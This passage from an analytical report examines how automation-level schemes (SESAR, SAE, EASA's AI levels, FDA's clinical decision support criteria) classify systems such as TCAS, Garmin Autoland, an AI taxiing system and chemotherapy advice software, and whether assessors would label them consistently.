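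The project doesn't seem to have tested whether independent assessors would choose the same codes. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *16.05.01 Final Project Report* describes three versions of the guidance, feedback at two stages and a test application, but no comparison of assessors' codes. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a newer scheme compatible with the taxonomy, only describes plans for validation. Any conclusion about consistency here therefore rests on conflicting labels and on argument.

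### A collision avoidance instruction

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and warns the crew when one is too close or approaching too fast. If there is a risk of collision, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to fly at a particular vertical speed.

In the conventional procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and then raises or lowers the nose until the vertical speed matches the instruction. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre if it is already on. Aircraft with this mode have been in service since November 2009. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any moment and fly by hand.

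Airbus made the change because, as Save and colleagues report, surprise and stress had led some crews to respond badly, causing unnecessary altitude changes and injuries in the cabin. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a requirements document, also found that pilots often did not respond in the way TCAS was designed for. It proposed extending the automatic response to all aircraft with TCAS.

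The two aircraft have the same codes at the first three stages. TCAS gathers the positions of other aircraft using criteria the pilot does not see (A5). It compares their paths with limits set by its designers and raises an alert (B5). It then chooses a manoeuvre and announces it (C4).

The two cases differ in the action. When the autopilot is flying, the machine starts and carries out the manoeuvre, and the crew can watch and interrupt, so the code is D6. The project gave two codes for the manual response of a pilot flying by hand, D1 in Save and colleagues and D2 in Save's later article.

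D2 is the better fit because it covers guidance from a system while the person keeps control, which includes a computed target on a cockpit display. D1 covers only help from mechanical tools without software. Save led the project and wrote the later article, so the two ratings are not independent, but they show that people who know the taxonomy well can apply it differently to a familiar function. The discrepancy does not affect who has the initiative, because D1 and D2 are both well below D5.

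A disagreement over the decision would matter more. Save reasons that TCAS gives the pilot one directed action, unlike a controller's tool that offers a suggestion. But an assessor who thinks the captain may refuse the instruction could choose C2, where the machine proposes one or more options and the person remains free to do something else. The machine decides at C4 but not at C2, so choosing between them requires a judgment about the captain's authority that can't be made by studying the equipment.

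If C4 is right, the machine decides in the manual case and the human carries out the decision, which reverses the usual picture of assistance. By the monitoring test, however, the crew is assisted whether it flies the manoeuvre manually or leaves it to the autopilot. Save rejects the idea that automatic flying takes the pilot out of the loop, since the crew must still monitor the manoeuvre, be ready to talk to air traffic control and act when TCAS reports that the conflict is over. The autopilot's manoeuvre would count as delegated under a rule that drew its boundary at D5, but as assistance, like the Level 2 car, under a rule based on monitoring.

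### An emergency landing with a conscious crew

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for smaller aircraft. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. It can start by itself, or a passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes a 2020 award citation that describes the system as landing an aircraft "without human intervention".

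Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The Air Current, an aviation news site, quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, saying the emergency descent mode and Autoland "automatically engaged exactly as designed" when the cabin altitude passed the safe limit. Autoland took the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt.

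Both pilots were conscious when the aircraft broadcast that its pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's first report, *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, repeated the claim, and AVweb later added a link to a correction. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* says the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The operator called this a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

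That headline is slightly misleading. According to the operator, the system activated automatically and the crew decided not to switch it off. On the ten-level scale, they chose not to use a veto and never gave approval. Anyone who heard only the radio messages would also have been wrong about the crew's role, even if every listener agreed.

The SESAR project's 26 functions did not include Autoland, which Garmin introduced in 2019, but the project's wording can be applied to both cases.

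| Stage | TCAS, pilot flies | TCAS, autopilot flies | Autoland on 20 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A5 | A5 | A5 |
| Analysing information | B5 | B5 | B5 |
| Deciding | C4 | C4 | C4: chose the airport and announced its intentions |
| Acting | D1 or D2 | D6 | D6: started by itself, and the crew could stop it |
| Must someone watch? | Yes | Yes | Not for the system to finish the landing |

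Autoland's D6 code depends on the people on board. If a passenger presses the button, the code drops to D4 because a person started the sequence. If both pilots are unconscious and nobody else is aboard, no one can monitor or interrupt the landing, which seems to fit D8. An assessor could still keep D6 because the controls allow an interruption. The definition does not specify whether "can" refers to what the equipment permits or to what the people are able to do.

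The crew's position is harder to label. Garmin designed Autoland to complete the landing with nobody able to supervise it, so by that standard the pilots had delegated the flight. But they were still the pilots and had a duty to step in if something went wrong. According to *Colorado King Air Uses Garmin Autoland to Complete First Real-World Emergency Landing*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, they monitored the system while it continued. If so, they may have been watching with a view to immediate intervention, which the British definition of autonomous travel excludes.

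"Delegated" seems the better label for the landing, because the King Air's system was designed to work without its pilots, who were an extra safeguard, whereas a Level 2 car needs its driver. The pilots would still have been responsible if they had watched the aircraft descend toward a mountain and done nothing, because they had kept the authority to take back the task. A single label for the flight would therefore omit either the delegation or the authority they kept.

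### Whether a higher level predicts better performance

Save and his colleagues wanted their levels to help designers choose how much to automate, and some of their examples show how much the best level depends on the setting. They compared tools that warn controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Some tools check a planned instruction only when the controller asks, while others raise alerts automatically. Automatic alerts worked better in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the tool predicted their paths less accurately and raised more nuisance alerts, so the lower level, checking only on request, was the better compromise.

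The team also looked at two versions of a tool for sequencing arrivals. One gave the controller a rough number of minutes an aircraft should gain or lose, and the other gave an exact speed and a time to begin descending. Controllers preferred the rougher advice because terrain and other constraints often ruled out the ideal descent, and they could choose how to lose the required minutes. Save calls the exact version a higher level of automation. Yet controllers could depart from the advice in both versions, which seems to put both at C2 under the taxonomy's definitions. If so, the codes do not distinguish the two versions by the difference that mattered to controllers.

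In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for a more general pattern in 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions within each experiment, with 0 for manual work and higher numbers for more automation. A version ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation within a stage, automated a later stage, or both.

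These rules cannot rank every pair of systems. For example, one program might analyse all the data but recommend nothing, while another does little analysis but suggests an action. Neither is clearly more automated, because the first has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage and the second has a lower level at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison, so the ranking was unambiguous, but this also left out the cases on which raters would be most likely to differ.

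Onnasch assigned the ranks, and Wickens and Manzey checked them. They reported no kappa or other measure of agreement. Checking can catch mistakes, but it is not independent rating, because the checker has already seen the first rater's answer. The task was also easier than placing a system on the SESAR scales, because a researcher can often tell which of two experimental conditions has more automation without knowing whether either is C2 or C4.

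The researchers also converted the outcomes to ranks. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise they tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
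| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better results in normal use and worse results after a failure. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The correlation with results in normal use is by far the best supported. The correlation with workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the correlation with awareness narrowly met it.

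The researchers then singled out six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In these, the correlation with normal performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. They suggest that people who choose their own actions keep better track of what is happening, and so can take over more easily.

The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The researchers found this pattern after the main analysis, and the values for the individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure. Those two had correlations of −0.82 and −1, which average to about the reported figure, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. Most of the 18 experiments used students, so the result may not hold for pilots with thousands of hours of practice.

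Even if the result is right, it concerns the step from the B scale to the C scale and does not show where assistance becomes delegation. An arrival tool that suggests a speed is already on the C scale, but the controller still approves every instruction, so by any of the tests discussed so far the tool only assists. People may therefore start to lose the ability to work without a machine while they still formally make every decision.

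### The dispute over level schemes

The strongest criticism of these scales came from people who had worked with them for years. In 2018, the engineer David Kaber argued that the levels describe who does what but give too little detail about how people respond. In his later slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), he called for descriptions of human responses at each level that researchers could use to build more detailed design frameworks. He was also troubled by the inconsistent results of individual experiments.

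This is mainly an argument about prediction. Two assessors could agree that a tool is at C2 without knowing whether controllers will trust it too much. But Kaber's example from driving also affects how levels are assigned. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he thought Level 3 should involve the human more, including in monitoring the surroundings, which J3016 requires of the driver only up to Level 2. An assessor who used Kaber's version would therefore disagree with one who used SAE's about which cars belong at Level 3.

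In his commentary *The Risks of Discretization*, Christopher Miller objected to dividing automation into levels at all, because even a good scheme loses information when it reduces a relationship with many aspects to a few levels. The two arrival tools illustrate this problem. His objection concerns validity, or what a label can describe, and doesn't imply that raters will disagree. Coarse categories can make agreement easier, because assessors have fewer distinctions to argue over.

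Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning went further and doubted that levels were useful for design. They had studied automation in nuclear control rooms, and their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) was subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". In their reply to Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They concluded that researchers should develop design principles from observations of real work, because predictions deduced from experimental data are unlikely to hold in complex systems. EE World quotes Sheridan, who helped to write the original ten levels, as saying that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective".

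Mica Endsley, who had run some of the early experiments, defended the levels, replying that the level of automation remained a key part of design. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Neither reply depends on assessors assigning levels consistently, because a designer can benefit from considering several levels even if two outsiders would later label the finished product differently.

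Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect with qualified operators in a realistic simulation and found little sign of it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected to the study's low statistical power and some of its measures, and thought it gave too little weight to the operators' own reports. Endsley also blamed methodological limitations and conceptual errors for the failure to find the effect.

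A small study can easily miss a real effect, so low statistical power weakens the evidence against the lumberjack effect among professionals, but it doesn't add evidence for it. Because the 2014 analysis included so few experts, the effect seems reasonably well supported in the laboratory but unsettled in control rooms and cockpits.

One of Wickens and colleagues' objections, which questioned whether Jamieson and Skraaning had tested a suitable kind of automation, is relevant to how degrees of automation are assigned. If researchers disagree about what counts as a higher degree of automation, a failed prediction could mean that the theory is wrong or that someone ranked the conditions wrongly. Inconsistent rankings would also tend to make any real correlation between automation and performance look weaker. Comparing rankings from independent raters could help separate these explanations,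 but neither the 2014 analysis nor the SESAR project reported such a comparison.

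## The European aviation regulator's levels for artificial intelligence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from the same four stages of a task as the SESAR taxonomy, but it gives each system a single level. It set out its current levels in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper is for companies seeking approval for systems that use machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects while it prepares formal rules.

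Only systems with at least one machine learning model get a level. A conventional autopilot has none, however much of the flight it handles.

### Six levels and the user's authority

EASA defines authority as the ability of the system or its end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, to make decisions without the other's approval.

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority |
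|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with the user directing its decisions | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts automatically, with the user able to override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting |
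| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

At 2A, the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in "relative independence". At 3A, the user steps in only when safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

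The monitoring test places the boundary between assistance and delegation at the step from 2B to 3A, because users actively monitor the system up to 2B and wait for alerts at 3A. This corresponds to the boundary between SAE Levels 2 and 3. A virtual co-pilot that talks to the captain and flies part of the descent would still count as assistance under this test. A test based on who decides would place the boundary lower, but EASA's wording does not make clear exactly where.

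The user has full authority at both Level 1B and Level 2A, so an assessor has to distinguish them by what the system does.

An applicant begins by listing the end users, their responsibilities and the high-level tasks they perform with the system. The applicant then defines the system, describes how the work will be divided in operation, and chooses a level. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. A system that meets the criteria for several levels gets the highest, and keeps it even during phases of flight when the system only gives advice. Under the SAE scheme, by contrast, a car's level depends on which feature the driver has switched on.

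EASA also warns applicants not to split a system into very small functions, because that can produce too high a level. For example, a program that advises a pilot on where to divert might also choose and download weather reports automatically. The pilot isn't expected to oversee the download, so the program is still level 1B.

### Suggesting a radio frequency

One of EASA's use cases is an application that helps the pilot, its end user, with the high-level task of changing radio frequency. It listens to air traffic control, recognizes any frequency the controller mentions, and suggests it to the pilot, who validates or amends the entry. EASA counts a choice between two options as a decision, so the application supports decision-making and belongs at level 1B.

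After accepting the suggestion, the pilot may tune the radio by hand, or the application may enter the frequency automatically. EASA classifies both as Level 1B, although it says they need different degrees of assessment.

This answer is hard to reconcile with other parts of Issue 2. In the introduction, EASA writes that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, which would exclude the automatic version. In a note to the classification rules, EASA then allows automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the level. Yet EASA also assigns Level 2A to a system that carries out a decision the user has already made, such as an assistant that configures an aircraft for its approach. In its announcement of Issue 2, EASA (2024) describes Level 2 systems as taking decisions automatically under human oversight, which doesn't fit an approach assistant that acts on the pilot's decision.

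In both the radio and approach examples, the pilot decides and the machine acts, but the radio example is 1B and the approach example is 2A. An assessor could explain the difference by the size of the action. Entering a frequency is one step, whereas configuring an aircraft takes several, which the assistant may have to time and order itself. EASA also excludes tasks performed by subsystems without machine learning, but this seems a weaker explanation because conventional equipment both tunes the radio and moves the flaps. EASA doesn't specify how many steps one approval can cover before a system moves from 1B to 2A.

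If the application instead enters the frequency after five seconds unless the pilot objects, it both decides and acts, and the pilot's role changes from approving the entry to vetoing it. On the most natural reading, this makes the application Level 2A.

The answer is less clear if the application enters the frequency only in the radio's standby slot, where it has no effect until the pilot switches to it. An assessor who looks at the whole task of changing frequency could keep the application at 1B because the pilot still makes the decision. Another who counts filling the slot as an action would choose 2A. EASA's warning about small functions favours 1B, while its rule about doubtful cases favours 2A.

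The 1B classification also has a validity problem. EASA expects the application to help when the audio is poor, and it identifies complacency and over-reliance as risks. But a pilot who couldn't hear the controller clearly is badly placed to check the suggestion. The application may therefore be most useful when the pilot's approval is least reliable as a check, and it would still be classified as 1B.

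### Taxiing an airliner

Boeing is researching a system that taxis an airliner between the gate and the runway. As EASA describes it, the system listens to ground control, reads back the clearance, plans a route and shows it to the crew. Once the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it controls the thrust, brakes and steering. If its laser sensors detect an obstacle, it stops, follows the obstacle or goes around it. The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead and can override it at any time.

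Applying EASA's steps to this description gives 2A. The crew confirms the route, but the system moves the aircraft and decides how to deal with obstacles, so it does more than support a decision. The crew can intervene in every action, as Level 2 requires. The division of work is also settled in advance, with the system taxiing and the crew watching. That division stays the same when ground control changes the clearance and the system changes its route, so 2A fits better than 2B, although an assessor might argue that the route change justifies 2B.

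Changing one feature at a time shows which differences affect the level.

| Change to the taxiing system | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It proposes a route, and a pilot taxis by hand | 1B | It only supports the crew's choice |
| It sets off after ten seconds unless the crew cancels | 2A | The crew can still intervene in every action |
| It and the pilot can divide steering and speed differently as conditions change | 2B | They reallocate tasks in real time |
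| The crew does other work until an alert | 3A | The crew steps in only when alerted |
| Nobody oversees it | 3B | No user is involved |

Moving from approval to veto raises the radio application from 1B to 2A but leaves the taxiing system at 2A. EASA also classes as 2A an automatic landing in which the system proceeds at decision height without asking, although the pilot can still go around. Level 2A therefore includes both approval and veto, which are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder.

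The 3A result is more debatable. The crew would still have brakes and steering within reach, and EASA's main requirement for Level 2 is that the user can intervene in every action. An assessor who judges by the available controls could therefore keep the system at 2A, while one who judges by what the crew is doing would choose 3A. EASA's definitions refer to the user's "capability" to monitor, and a pilot reading a checklist has that capability without using it. The duty to monitor appears in the applicant's account of how the crew will operate the system. As with the SAE levels, the classification depends heavily on documents the applicant writes, although EASA requires the applicant to justify its choice.

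### Cooperation and collaboration

In cooperation (2A), the system helps users reach their own goals by performing tasks assigned in advance. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system share a goal and can change who does what as the situation develops. EASA also expects them to have "shared situation awareness", roughly a common picture of what is happening, and to communicate well enough to maintain it, neither of which is necessary at 2A.

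EASA illustrates level 2B, collaboration, with a descent in which the system manages the speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. Dividing the work this way isn't enough to make it collaboration, since a conventional autothrottle can already hold the speed while a pilot flies by hand. The difference between 2A and 2B is whether the division of work can change, so an observer in the cockpit couldn't tell them apart if the division stayed the same throughout the descent.

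Even a change in how tasks are divided between the pilot and the system may not settle the level. EASA describes a system for managing altitude that might adjust only the speed during cruise but also control the flaps and thrust during the climb. If the designers fixed these assignments for each phase of flight, the system could still be 2A. The level would be harder to assess if a system handed speed control to the pilot whenever turbulence passed a set threshold, because the designers chose the rule in advance but the handover happens in response to events. One assessor could call this a predefined pattern and another a reallocation in real time.

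EASA allows either the person or the machine to perform a given task, but not both at once. Although it describes their collaboration as teamwork, the arrangement is therefore closer to traded control than to shared control.

Shared situation awareness is also hard to assess. EASA concedes that an AI system has only a "situation representation" and says it uses "situation awareness" for ease of reading. An assessor still has to decide what counts as evidence that the pilot and the system understand the situation in the same way. A display of the system's plans might be enough, or the system might have to detect that the pilot has misunderstood something.

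The criteria for collaboration can also conflict. One system might converse fluently but perform only fixed tasks, while another might reassign tasks without conversing at all. EASA's rule for doubtful cases would favour 2B for both, which would make the labels more consistent but could hide the difference between the systems.

### What depends on the level

The importance of each boundary varies by field. For the certification of aircraft and their equipment, EASA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, but expects to need new guidance at 2B because the user gives up some authority. Rules on operating procedures and aircrew would also need revision at 2B. A dispute over whether a system is 2A or 2B could therefore affect an aircraft maker more than one over whether it is 1B or 2A.

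In maintenance, the step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters more because a human has to sign off each completed task. This is straightforward at Level 1, where the software only advises an engineer. At Level 2, people would have to sign off work that the system had performed, and EASA thinks this could limit what the system may do. Level 3 doesn't fit the current maintenance rules.

EASA grades how serious a failure would be separately from the AI level. For airborne equipment, it will initially reject components built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, if they fall in the two most critical grades, whatever their AI level. A 1B program whose bad advice could cause a crash might therefore be ineligible, while a 2A system with less serious failures could be eligible.

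EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 and opened a three-month consultation. EASA based the proposal on the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal should help the industry prepare for rules on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which are Levels 1 and 2.

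EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article, that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority and also uses their effect on safety to adjust assurance requirements. Two systems at the same level could therefore need different amounts of evidence. The proposal also bars systems from learning in service, so a company would have to retrain the model offline and document the update.

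Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, marks some ethics objectives as starting at Level 1 and others at Level 2, which shows how duties can increase with the level. Under such a scheme, moving the radio application from approval to veto would add duties even if it suggested the same frequencies.

These obligations are still proposals. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* described a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the general framework to the regulations for each field of aviation. Until those regulations change, an applicant can use the levels to prepare for approval, but a level alone isn't permission to operate.

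For tools that approved organizations use in their own work, EASA (2026) favours a different test. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on its output in safety-related work without that check. Because this test concerns what people do with the output, it may reveal a problem that the AI levels miss. For example, a maintenance planner who accepts every recommendation from a level 1B program formally has full authority but isn't independently verifying the recommendations.

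### What Issue 3 would change

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, invited comments until 12 August, and described it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a conference on 7–11 September, EASA still called Issue 3 "proposed", so its levels could still change.

The proposal adds guidance on Level 3, which Issue 2 had defined but not covered in detail. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge).

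EASA's conference paper describes a new Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. According to a summary on a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an assessor now asks first whether a person interacts directly with the system, then who makes the decision, and then how much authority the system has. Issue 2 starts at 1A, so it has no separate level for software that works entirely in the background.

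Under these questions, the radio application would stay at 1B, because the pilot deals with it directly and makes the decision, and the taxiing system would stay at 2A, because it acts automatically under the crew's oversight. A background program is more likely to change level. One use case in Issue 2 predicts aircraft climb and descent rates for air traffic management. If such a prediction only fed another program and did not affect any decision, it would seem to belong at Level 0. If a controller saw it on a screen, 1A would fit better.

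This new boundary could also cause disagreements. For example, a conventional program might combine the prediction with other data and show the controller a flight path. The controller would use the result without ever interacting with the machine learning model. This counts as direct contact if the assessor defines the system as everything up to the controller's screen, but not if the assessor defines it as the model alone.

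At Level 3, EASA now emphasizes whether the user is remote from the operation or absent from it. Issue 2 already distinguished 3A from 3B by whether a user was involved, so this looks more like a development of the old criterion than a replacement. According to mefby, the proposal adds two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors the operation in place of a person.

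Delegating oversight to a machine would make the drone example harder to classify. The fleet is at 3A when a human operator responds to alerts. If a separate machine replaced the operator, the fleet would seem to move to 3B, although something would still be watching the drones. It's also debatable whether a machine can provide the human oversight that the AI Act requires. People would have designed the machine and set its limits, but none of them would be watching when it had to decide whether to end a flight.

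EASA has also changed the names of the levels. In the 2023 draft of Issue 2, it called all of Level 2 "human-machine collaboration". In the final version, it renamed Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and kept "collaboration" only for Level 2B. An assessor who learned the term from the draft could therefore call the taxiing system collaborative when a colleague using the final version would not, even if they agreed about everything the system does.

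### Objections and consistency

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's article that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against rules that could grant AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work.

This is compatible with Level 1 and rules out 2B, where the system has some authority. Level 2A is harder to place because EASA gives the user full authority there, but its automatic landing system proceeds without asking the pilot. The association could reasonably say that the system has made a decision, while EASA could reply that the pilot directs it and can reverse what it does. They could agree that humans should keep full authority and still disagree about whether they do at 2A.

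In the same article, EASA points to human oversight, the initial limits on critical uses and the ban on learning in service. These measures are relevant to the systems' safety, but they don't address the association's objection that a machine shouldn't have decision-making authority.

Informed readers can also describe the levels differently from EASA. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that people can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at 3B. Users can also override the system at Level 2, so his description doesn't separate 2B from 3A. EASA separates them by a limit on when the user may intervene, which his description leaves out. One summary in a trade article is weak evidence of confusion.

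EASA's MLEAP project, which researched machine learning approval, studied whether models are robust and work on new data, and whether their training data are complete and representative. An applicant needs to know these things whatever the level, but they don't help two assessors choose between levels 2A and 2B.

The procedure in Issue 2 requires the applicant to justify one classification but doesn't include a second, independent one, so it doesn't measure how often assessors agree. The reasons to expect inconsistency come from EASA's wording and examples. The rule that doubtful cases take the higher level may help, but only if assessors are unsure about the same cases. An assessor who is confident that the radio application is 1B, for example, has no reason to apply the rule.

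A direct test could give several certification specialists the same operating descriptions, including pairs that differ only in whether the pilot approves or vetoes an action. It would need to report the specialists' agreement separately at the 1B–2A and 2A–2B boundaries. The test would probably have to use proposed systems, because Mitchell says EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, which would leave few approved products near either boundary.

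## The US test of whether a clinician can review software's advice

EASA's preferred test for tools depends on whether someone fully and independently verifies their output. US law has a related test for medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, if its maker intends those professionals to be able to review the basis for the advice. Because the condition concerns the maker's intent, software can be exempt even if none of its users review that basis.

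The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and many need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. "Clinical decision support" is a loose term for software that helps with medical decisions, ranging from vaccination reminders to programs that recommend a drug. Only some of this software is a device, so a maker needs to know whether its product is one.

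### Four criteria for an exemption

The exemption applies to individual software functions, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. To be exempt, a function must meet all four criteria in the statute, which GovInfo publishes. FDA numbers the criteria 1 to 4, and this table adds names for convenience.

| Criterion | What the maker must intend | A function that fails |
|---|---|---|
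| Input | It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system | Finding a nodule in a CT scan |
| Content | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline | Building a 3D model from a scan |
| Support | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
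| Review | It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it | Suggesting follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which information it used |

The input and content criteria concern the data that the software uses. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

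The support and review criteria concern how work is divided between person and machine. Like design intent in driving, they depend on a declared purpose.

Congress let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation. To do so, the secretary must find that using a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish the evidence with a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. The secretary must also consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. This factor reflects working conditions more closely than the exemption does, because overcrowding in an emergency department can take away an opportunity that the maker intended to provide, although professionals who have the opportunity may still not use it.

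### A boundary within assisted operation

The four criteria separate unregulated software from regulated software, a boundary that only partly matches the one between assistance and delegation. A program that prescribed drugs without a clinician's approval would be delegated, and it would be regulated as a device because it replaced a professional's judgement. A program that only advises a clinician can be either exempt or regulated, so the exempt functions are a subset of the assisted ones.

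Radiology has many assisted systems that are regulated as devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two that draft reports on chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. FDA gave both a "Breakthrough Device" designation in 2026, which helps a product through development and review but does not permit its sale. Both products assist, since a radiologist reviews each draft, but they are still devices because they analyse an image.

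FDA treats a similar program differently if it starts from the radiologist's own written findings. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that summarizes those findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, if the program meets the remaining conditions. The radiologist makes the final decision in both cases, and only the input differs.

There is a practical reason to treat them differently. A radiologist can check a summary against their own findings in a minute, but checking a machine's reading of an X-ray means reading the X-ray again. The input criterion doesn't depend on how easily the output can be checked, though, so a program that showed exactly how it had read an image would still be a device. An assessor who took regulation as a sign of delegation would therefore mislabel both report-drafting products.

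### One recommendation or several

The statute doesn't define what it means to support a professional or to review the basis for a recommendation, so FDA has issued guidance explaining how it interprets these terms. The guidance is not binding, but a software maker that ignores it risks selling what FDA considers an unapproved device.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA took the support criterion to mean offering options. A program could list or rank treatments, but one that gave a specific output or directive, such as a risk score for a particular disease, was a device. FDA cited automation bias, arguing that clinicians are more likely to accept software's advice without considering other information when it gives a single answer rather than a list.

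On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, this put the boundary between level 3 (a few options) and level 4 (one recommendation), much lower than any boundary in the driving or aviation schemes. A ranked list was permitted, but it comes close to a single recommendation if clinicians usually take the first item, and FDA offered no evidence about how often they do.

Critics thought FDA had read too much into the statute's use of the plural "recommendations". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), developers seemed to have to offer a list of options even where only one was clinically appropriate. The National Law Review reports that in January 2025 FDA rejected a formal petition against its interpretation and defended the 2022 guidance, then loosened some of the same positions a year later.

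FDA published the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. In the corrected text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a specific output still fails the support criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets every other criterion, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. FDA also deleted the statement that risk scores are specific outputs, and gave several as examples of functions against which it would not enforce those rules.

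Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a blog about FDA law, that this approach has much the same result for a developer as an exemption but lets FDA withdraw its tolerance later. It also creates a third category between exempt software and actively regulated software. Two assessors could agree that FDA would not actively regulate a program and still disagree about whether it is legally a device.

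The new condition is hard to apply. Covington notes that FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. This is a medical judgement, and often the one a doctor would consult the software to make. The answer may also vary between patients, so the same program could meet the condition for one patient but not for another.

An assessor who follows FDA's wording would probably regulate more programs than one who reasons from its examples. One program that the examples leave unregulated recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from. Another predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events rather than recommending an option.

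### A chemotherapy program under both versions

A program might take a patient's cancer diagnosis and biopsy results, which a pathologist has confirmed, and give the oncologist the name of one approved chemotherapy drug. In 2022, FDA listed a nearly identical program as a device because it gave a specific treatment output. The program would have met the support criterion if it had instead shown all the approved drugs for that cancer.

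The 2026 list of devices no longer includes the program. Its closest counterpart is now among the exempt examples, but FDA has reworded it to describe a program that tells a clinician that a patient belongs to the population for which FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. That is a narrower claim than naming the drug to use, because a patient can qualify for a drug that isn't the best choice.

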